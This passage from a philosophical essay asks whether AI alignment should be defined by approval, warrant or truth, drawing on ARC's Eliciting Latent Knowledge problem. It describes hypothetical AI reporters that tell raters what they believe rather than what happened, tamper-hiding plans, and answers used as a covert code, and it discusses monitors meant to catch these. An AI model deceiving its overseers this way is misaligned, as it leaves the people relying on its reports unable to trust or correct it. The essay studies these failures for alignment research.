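Jill also knows that A is *not* the best drug in the fact-relative sense, since either B or C must be better. This is a problem for some definitions of alignment by idealised approval. An evaluator who knew every relevant fact would approve B, so an AI doctor that prescribed A would count as misaligned. But we would not want an AI to gamble with John's life, even if it happened to choose the right drug. The evaluator should judge the choice given the evidence the AI had. Christiano suggests that the overseer of an action needs to know only what the AI knows. This gives the right result here, because an overseer with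 Jill's evidence would approve A.

In Jackson's example, unlike the father's, there is a fact about which drug cures John, and a laboratory could find it out. Suppose instead that an AI has to advise a surgeon about an unconscious man with no relatives or medical record, who will die within the hour without an operation. The hospital's rule is to do what the patient would have chosen. If nothing in his life bears on the choice, an anti-realist will not assume that one option, operating or not operating, follows the rule and the other breaks it. An evidence-relative judgement is still possible, because the AI and the surgeon can examine the evidence they have.

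If 30% of similar patients refused the operation, the AI should advise the surgeon to operate unless operating on an unwilling man would be more than about 2.3 times (0.7 ÷ 0.3) as bad as letting a willing man die. A realist can treat the 30% as the probability that this man would have refused, while an anti-realist can treat it as a fact about other patients and choose the policy that best served those whose wishes were known. Either way, the AI can recommend the operation while admitting that it does not know what he would have chosen.

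Jülich makes a similar distinction between what an AI may say and what an institution should do. If a benefits office has to decide a claim by a legal deadline and its system returns "Undetermined", the office needs a separate rule for whether to delay, ask a human to review the case, or pay in the meantime. Criminal courts have such a rule in the presumption of innocence, which governs how they treat a defendant when the evidence is inconclusive.

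### Objections to judging by warrant

Someone has to judge warrant too, so a critic might say that this approach only replaces one kind of approval with another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Which Kind of Norm?* describes how little philosophers agree about the standard. They have argued for decades about the rules of assertion, which, unlike the rules of chess, cannot be looked up. Some think the standard varies with context, so that a guess is acceptable in a seminar but not in a courtroom. Dummett himself held in 1976 that what counts as warranting an assertion is partly a matter of convention and personal strategy.

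Jülich accepts much of this. A certificate shows that a claim meets a declared standard, but not that the standard is a good one. In his example, the congressional committee might itself be corrupt, and its finding could still satisfy the chatbot's rules.

The objection is correct that a definition by warrant is still a form of approval, with a stated standard for the evaluator. But this definition makes her task much easier, because she can examine the AI's grounds but has no access to the father's character. People will disagree about borderline cases, such as the 999 patients in 1,000, but an unqualified claim without evidence fails every standard in the table.

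Judging an output is harder when the AI understands more than its judge. *Truthful AI* notes that if evaluators cannot follow a system's reasoning, they must either penalise claims that may be true or take the system's word for them. Suppose only the AI can read the sensor pattern that shows the diamond is gone, so no auditor can check it. Jülich's rule would then forbid the AI to state flatly that the diamond was stolen, even though it is right and the owner would want to know. The AI should at least be free to raise the alarm and say that nobody has been able to check its evidence.

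Refusing to answer has other drawbacks. *Truthful AI* points out that a system that never says anything is perfectly truthful, and that people may stop reading caveats if every sentence has one. Jülich adds that if a chatbot keeps answering "Undetermined" to a general charge against a named politician, people may suspect she has something to hide, although the only reason for the answer may be that general charges are so hard to refute. He suggests that the system also assess specific allegations, which evidence can more easily disprove. People whose lives leave few or poor records may receive "Undetermined" more often and wait longer for decisions, so he recommends that institutions monitor how often each group receives it.

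Certificates also help only if people read them. Jülich cites an experiment on political searches in which cues such as cited sources did not make participants significantly more likely to choose to check an answer. He takes this as a reason not to leave the burden of checking to citizens. It is also a reason to have auditors check certificates regularly, rather than only after a complaint from the public.

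A claim can have excellent warrant and still do harm because it is false. Suppose a thief replaces the diamond with a perfect copy, and no sensor or routine inspection detects the swap. The AI reports that the diamond is in the vault, so the owner does not call the police until the thief is far away. Under Lackey's norm, the AI did nothing wrong. Under the knowledge norm, it asserted something it did not know, since nobody can know a falsehood. Williamson would say that it broke the rule but had a good excuse. Critics such as Lackey object that this introduces a second sense of "proper" merely to save the rule.

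The developer can use both judgements. The AI drew the right conclusion from its evidence, so penalising it might teach it to doubt good evidence. But the report misled the owner, which is a reason to install better sensors and have an expert examine the stone.

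## Should truth replace approval in the definition of alignment?

The owner of the copied diamond wanted to know whether her diamond was in the vault. It was not, and she will take little comfort in her AI's excellent grounds for saying it was. A realist concludes that an output making a claim should count as aligned only if the claim is true. On this view, approval and warrant matter because they help people find out which claims are true.

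### Two reporters with the same score

The most detailed support for this view in AI research comes from *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, which Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu wrote for ARC in December 2021. In their version of the vault, an AI operates a building full of sensors and moving parts. A *predictor* forecasts what the camera will show if the AI takes a given sequence of actions. People rate the forecast footage, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and the AI searches for the sequence with the best predicted rating. Some sequences are too complicated for anyone to follow, so the search may settle on one that swaps the diamond for a fake or tampers with the camera but still produces footage that looks good.

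The predictor can forecast that footage reliably only if something inside it reflects the tampering. Christiano, Cotra and Xu want to extract this information by adding a *reporter*, a component that reads the predictor's internal calculations and answers questions in ordinary language. Trainers would teach it on scenes simple enough for people to be sure what happened, hoping it would also answer correctly about scenes people cannot judge.

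Two different reporters could emerge. Suppose the predictor tracks what occupies each point in space, whereas a person thinks about where the diamond is, with answers such as "in the vault" or "in a robber's pack". The *direct translator* finds the diamond among the predictor's points and gives the matching human answer. The *human simulator* uses only the forecast footage and the list of actions to work out what a person who saw them would believe, and reports that.

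| Scene | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? | Trainer's label |
|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary day | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A clumsy theft in full view | No | No | No |
| A skilful theft with a looped camera | No | Yes | None that she can be sure of |

Training adjusts a reporter to reduce its *loss*, a measure of how far its answers depart from the trainers' labels. Both reporters have a loss of zero on the first two scenes, so nothing in the data favours the direct translator. If a trainer watches the looped footage and carelessly marks "Yes" as correct, training would favour the human simulator, because only its answer matches the label.

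Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022), an essay for general readers, describes how the same thing can happen to a chatbot. Trainers want it to answer truthfully when asked what happens if you break a mirror, so they mark "seven years of bad luck" as wrong and "nothing" as right. The chatbot may learn to tell the truth, or it may learn to say what its questioner believes is true. If any of the trainers' own answers are mistaken, only the second rule fits all of them.

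The human simulator gives the answers that the current rater would approve. If we define alignment by her approval, we cannot object when the camera footage is looped and the simulator answers "Yes" to whether the diamond is still there. To call that answer wrong, we need a standard other than her beliefs, and the obvious one is the fact that the diamond is gone.

A defender of approval will ask for a better evaluator, and Christiano, Cotra and Xu consider several. First they let a trusted operator plan a theft and label the scene herself, since she knows what she did even if no onlooker could tell. But a reporter could match her labels by simulating a person who checks for every trick a human could devise, and it would still miss a trick beyond human understanding. Next they imagine AI assistants that teach people new science, but training may give the predictor knowledge that this kind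 of science could not reach with a similar amount of computation. Finally they let people adopt whatever model of the world predicts best, but that model may contain nothing that obviously corresponds to "diamond".

These examples show how hard it is to improve approval with the resources developers would be willing to use, because Christiano, Cotra and Xu want a method that needs few resources beyond those used to train the AI without it. The examples do not show that approval and truth would differ for an evaluator with unlimited time and help. The three researchers even suggest that people who studied the best model for a few years might recognise which parts of it correspond to familiar things.

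### Clear cases only

To defeat a proposed method, a critic has to describe a case in which the AI gives a bad answer although it clearly knows better. Christiano, Cotra and Xu say that in a clear case, the question concerns something "out there" in the world, that thing has observable effects, and people roughly understand those effects. One clear case is a thief swapping the diamond for a fake and running away with the real one. They set aside unclear cases, such as a thief replacing the diamond's carbon atoms one at a time over many years.

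One can sometimes avoid a borderline question by asking about an object's history instead. If an AI assembles a strawberry from scratch, it is unclear whether the result counts as a strawberry, but clearly nobody picked it from a plant.

Another of their examples shows that a good translation need not be strictly true. Suppose an AI explains flu by viruses, while the people it reports to believe in miasma, a disease-causing vapour. Ten guests fall ill after a party. Christiano, Cotra and Xu think the AI should ideally answer that miasma was present, because the pattern these people call miasma has a real cause. If someone had poisoned the guests instead, the AI should not blame miasma. Miasma does not exist, so a definition that required literal truth would count "miasma was present" as wrong in both cases.

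They have no formal definition of what an AI knows, and they do not expect one before somebody solves the problem. Until then, they write, "the ultimate arbiter is human judgment". They also cannot say precisely what makes a translation correct. Their rough picture is that the AI's model and the human's both match reality, so the right translation goes from the AI's model to reality and from reality to the human's model. This is a realist picture, but researchers' considered approval still decides which answers count as failures. A realist can accept that, since judgement may be good evidence of the truth, but she still has no way to apply the standard without relying on judgement.

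The father's case fails their test because what he would have chosen had no observable effects. If we extend the comparison to this case anyway, the two reporters give the same answer. Given only that 30% of similar patients refused, the direct translator will report a 30% chance that he would have refused, and so will a human simulator that imitates a careful person with the same records. So this case, unlike the looped camera, gives us no reason to prefer truth to approval.

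### Progress since 2021

In early 2022, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) offered prizes for ways to train the direct translator. *ELK prize results* reports 197 proposals and $274,000 in awards. ARC sorted about 90% of the proposals into families and described a counterexample to each. Christiano had estimated perhaps a 50% chance that a solution exists for the worst case.

Some of the failures are relevant to claims that no one can check. One family of proposals rewards a reporter whose answers vary with what is really happening, since the human simulator gives the same answer whenever the footage is the same. But a reporter could use the predictor's internal state as a source of randomness to choose among the situations that a person would think possible, so its answers would vary without being more accurate.

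Another family rewards a reporter whose answers help a second AI with some task. The reporter could then use its answers as a code. The Alignment Research Center gives the example of events on the dark side of the moon. These have no bearing on any other answer, so the reporter can say whatever suits the code. Developers can avoid asking about the moon, but other details that observation doesn't settle are harder to exclude. Claims like the one about the father would suit such a code very well, because no one could show that the AI was wrong.

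Researchers at ARC later turned to detecting anomalies in a model's internal workings. Their method would find the usual explanation of why the predictor forecasts a safe-looking diamond, and raise an alarm when that explanation no longer accounts for the forecast. The alarm would not have to describe the theft. One critic objected that if "the AI knows about the theft" just means that the usual explanation fails, no example could ever count against the method.

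In his talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Yoshua Bengio accepts a partial solution to the problem that ARC posed. His team would label its training text so that a proven theorem appears as "X is true" and a tweet as "someone wrote X". The trained system would then classify statements as true, false or unknown. Bengio argues that, with enough data and computing power, people could trust its confident answers, although it might answer "unknown" about things it could have worked out. He also cannot completely rule out that the system's words would drift from their ordinary meanings.

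For uncertain matters, such as whether an action will cause harm, Bengio would ask whether the probability lies in a certain range. That question has a definite answer, given the data and the starting assumptions. In the father's case, "The probability that he would have refused is between 25% and 35%" becomes a claim about the result of a calculation. Someone with enough computing power could check it, so even an anti-realist can treat it as true or false.

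As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a method that meets ARC's worst-case standard. A developer who defines alignment by truth can state her aim for the vault, but she cannot yet guarantee that training will achieve it.

### Standards that nobody can audit

The first drawback of defining alignment by truth is that nobody could verify whether some outputs are aligned. Suppose a system makes 10,000 claims, of which 9,400 are true, 500 are false and 100 are like the one about the father. An auditor can establish only that between 94% and 95% are true. A realist who accepts bivalence says that there is an exact figure, while an anti-realist says that we are not entitled to assume there is one.

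If alignment is defined by truth, we can't test for it where claims can't be checked. This isn't a serious objection on its own, since a definition need not provide a test. A man may be guilty of murder even if no jury could ever have enough evidence to convict him, and we don't conclude that guilt means being convicted. The problem also affects few cases as long as uncheckable claims are rare.

Dummett's challenge is more serious. We know what it means for a man to have committed murder because someone could have witnessed it. Where no one could have, as with the father, the manifestation argument implies that a developer cannot show how asking for the truth differs from asking for what the evidence supports.

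A realist can still accept bivalence here. She can hold that "would have refused" applies to the father in the same sense as to a man whose refusal someone later observed, but this gives the developer nothing more to teach.

### Cheap truth and the intended interpretation

Another objection applies even to diamonds. A critic who approached the problem as a logician argued, in a post on an online forum for alignment researchers, that a translator could be perfectly honest and still useless. Logicians call a sentence true *under an interpretation*, which assigns things to its words. Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent set of sentences, in the standard logic of "all" and "some", is true under at least one interpretation. The trainers' labels are a set of sentences, and training searches for a dictionary that makes them true by linking their words to the predictor's internal states. That dictionary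 may not be the one the trainers had in mind.

Suppose the predictor has one internal variable for whether the diamond is in the vault and another for whether the camera shows it there. In 1,000 training scenes, the two variables always agree. One dictionary links "The diamond is in the vault" to the first variable, and another links it to the second. All 1,000 labels are true under either dictionary. If a thief loops the camera footage, a reporter that uses the second dictionary will report that the diamond is there. Its report is an honest translation and is true under that dictionary, but it misleads the owner.

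A reporter could also use a more elaborate dictionary, working out what the trainer would say about each scene and then constructing an interpretation that makes her answer true. She could never detect this from her labels, because the reporter would always agree with them.

Hilary Putnam had used a similar argument against realism in the late 1970s. His target was the realist belief that even an ideal theory, one that fitted every possible observation and was as simple as anyone could want, might be false.

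1. An ideal theory is consistent, so there is some collection of things, real or mathematical, of which it is true under a suitable interpretation.
2. With some technical conditions on size, we can pair off the things in that collection with the things in the world.
3. We can then reinterpret each word of the theory so that it stands for the partners of whatever it stood for in the collection.
4. Under this new interpretation, the theory is true of the world.
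5. A realist who says that the theory might still be false must mean that it is false under the *intended* interpretation, and must explain what makes one interpretation the intended one.

Suppose she answers that "diamond" stands for whatever causes people to use the word. Putnam replied that this adds another sentence to the theory, and that someone could reinterpret the word "causes" as well. He concluded at the time that truth could not be independent of what people would accept in ideal conditions, which led to the account in *Reason, Truth and History*.

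David Lewis gave the best-known reply in 1984. He said the realist claims that causes themselves fix what our words refer to, not that a *sentence* about causes does. He added that some ways of sorting things are more natural than others, so "diamond" refers to diamonds and not to an arbitrary set of objects that makes the same sentences true. This seems a fair answer to the charge that no interpretation could be special, though it leaves open how anyone would recognise the special one inside a machine.

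Developers have more ways to choose between dictionaries than Putnam's imagined theorist. They can stage a theft while the camera plays looped footage, which rules out the second dictionary. They can also penalise complicated dictionaries, although this counts against the correct one if it is complicated. The critic suggests tracking a predictor through training to see when each internal concept first appears, since the history of a word helps to fix its meaning. "Neptune" refers to a particular planet partly because astronomers gave it that name in 1846.

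The objection doesn't favor approval over truth, because the words "she would approve it" also need an interpretation. It does show that a definition of alignment has to mean "true as people intend the words". What people intend depends at least partly on how they use the words, which is the starting point of Dummett's argument.

Even truth in the intended sense may not be enough. The critic imagines a vault in 1763 that holds a lump of jade. A century later, chemists discovered that the word "jade" covered two minerals, jadeite and nephrite. Suppose the AI foresees that a process in the vault will turn the owner's jadeite into nephrite. If she asks whether the jade will still be there, "Yes" is true in the English of 1763. But she might care about the difference if she understood it, so the AI should at least warn her that its answer leaves out something she has no words for. An idealised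 evaluator who had learned some chemistry would notice the omission, but a definition that required only truth would allow it.

### Approved because true, or true because approved?

One might therefore keep approval as the definition and idealise the evaluator until her verdicts match the truth. Demski (2022) makes a good case for this in *ELK Thought Dump*. He imagines a reporter that gives the answer a person would reach by reasoning perfectly from a complete record of the predictor's calculations. Suppose another reporter did better. If people could come to see why, the perfect reasoner would already have taken the reason into account. Otherwise, they could never rationally trust that reporter, because its success would look like luck to them.

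Demski admits that the proposal is a bit absurd, since it tells people to apply the best human thinking without saying what that is. Christiano faced the same difficulty with "reflection" in *Abstract approval-direction*, and in practice he expected developers to train on what people conclude after perhaps a week with AI assistants. Those conclusions reflect the actual approval of well-informed people, which may fall well short of the ideal.

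The argument also concerns trust. A realist can agree that nobody could rationally rely on the lucky reporter and still say that its answers are true. A question from Plato's *Euthyphro* helps decide whether this matters for a definition. Euthyphro says that the pious is what all the gods love. Socrates asks whether the gods love it because it is pious, or whether it is pious because they love it. Euthyphro accepts the first option. In that case, their love is a response to piety and cannot be what piety consists in, even if the gods never make a mistake.

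We can likewise ask whether an output is aligned because the evaluator would approve it, or whether she would approve it because it is aligned. Even if her verdicts match the truth about every vault, she rejects the report about the looped camera because the diamond is gone, not the other way round. So the facts about the vault explain her verdicts, and her approval is a very good guide to those facts.

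The answer may be different for other outputs. If a user asks for a birthday poem that she will enjoy, the poem succeeds because she enjoys it, and there is nothing else for her to be wrong about. Wright drew the same contrast between subjects in which the best judgements *detect* the facts and those in which they help to *determine* them. Shape is a plausible example of the first and colour of the second.

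In the father's case, as in the vault, a careful evaluator has a reason for her verdict. She rejects the AI's sentence because the AI had no evidence for it, not because of what the father would have chosen. The Euthyphro question therefore counts against treating approval as basic here, but it doesn't show that truth should replace approval.

It also creates a dilemma for anyone who idealises the evaluator. She can describe the evaluator without mentioning truth, for example as someone with a year to think and access to every record, but then nothing guarantees that the verdicts match the facts. Or she can give the evaluator whatever it takes to get the answer right, as Wright warned against doing with Putnam's good conditions, but then her definition of alignment relies on truth.

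### Four definitions compared

The table applies four definitions of alignment to an AI that reports the diamond as safe when the camera footage is looped, and to the AI that says the father would have refused. Throughout, truth is necessary but not sufficient for alignment.

| Definition | "The diamond is still in the vault" | "He would have refused" | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval alone | Aligned if the present rater decides, misaligned if the evaluator knows about the loop | Aligned if the family decides and approves, possibly unsettled if an idealised evaluator decides | Deception can pass, or someone has to specify the ideal evaluator |
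| Truth alone | Misaligned | Settled but undiscoverable for a realist; an anti-realist may not assume that it is settled | Lucky guesses pass, and nobody can audit some outputs |
| Truth as the standard, approval as evidence | Misaligned, although the rater's approval suggested otherwise | Same as for truth alone, with no evidence from approval | Someone has to measure how well approval tracks truth |
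| A choice made subject by subject | Misaligned, because the claim is false | Misaligned, because the AI had no grounds | Someone has to sort the claims and deal with mixtures |

Actual approval alone is the easiest definition of alignment to use, but under that definition the rater can't be mistaken. Experiments show that this matters when judges are only partly informed, because training can then reward a system for hiding its failures.

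Defining alignment by truth alone has a strange consequence in the father's case. Suppose one AI tells the family that he would have refused, another says that it is not the case that he would have refused, and neither has any evidence. A realist who accepts bivalence must say that one of them meets the condition for alignment and the other does not, although neither did anything better than the other. No one could learn which was which, so a developer who wanted to reward the aligned system could only guess.

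The third definition avoids this problem wherever people can measure how approval relates to truth. Suppose that 90% of an AI's reports about vaults are true, and that raters approve 95% of the true reports and 40% of the false ones. An approved report is then true with probability 0.855 ÷ (0.855 + 0.04), or about 96%. If the AI becomes so good at fooling the raters that they also approve 95% of the false reports, the probability falls to 90%, and an approved report is no more likely to be true than any other. The developer can detect this change only by opening some of the vaults. In the case of the father, she has no equivalent check, so she cannot estimate either approval rate.

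The third definition seems the best of the four for claims that someone could check, or could have checked at the time. It explains why the human simulator fails and why better evaluators help, and it gives the developer a reason to keep testing them.

If we choose subject by subject, we can keep this answer for the vault and judge the claim about the father by its warrant. Christiano, Cotra and Xu make a similar division in their plans for using a solution. They want truthful answers to plain factual questions, such as whether people are safe and have eaten. For large questions of value, they propose a kind of idealised approval, in which a person chooses whom to trust with the decision, perhaps herself tomorrow, that person chooses in turn, and the AI eventually acts on what the last person in the chain would like.

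Sorting claims in this way is difficult. A developer whose system keeps making false claims has a motive to reclassify them as matters of opinion. Many outputs also mix subjects, as when an AI tells the family, "Your father would have refused, so the hospital did nothing wrong by not offering him the operation." The first half is a claim about what would have happened and the second is a moral judgement. If the first needs only warrant and the second has to survive all further moral argument, someone must explain what the inference between them is supposed to preserve. Philosophers who think that truth itself differs from subject to subject face the same problem with mixed arguments. One answer is to require warrant for every step, whatever else each subject requires. The AI's argument would then fail because its first half lacks warrant, and no one would have to decide what kind of truth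 a moral judgement can have.
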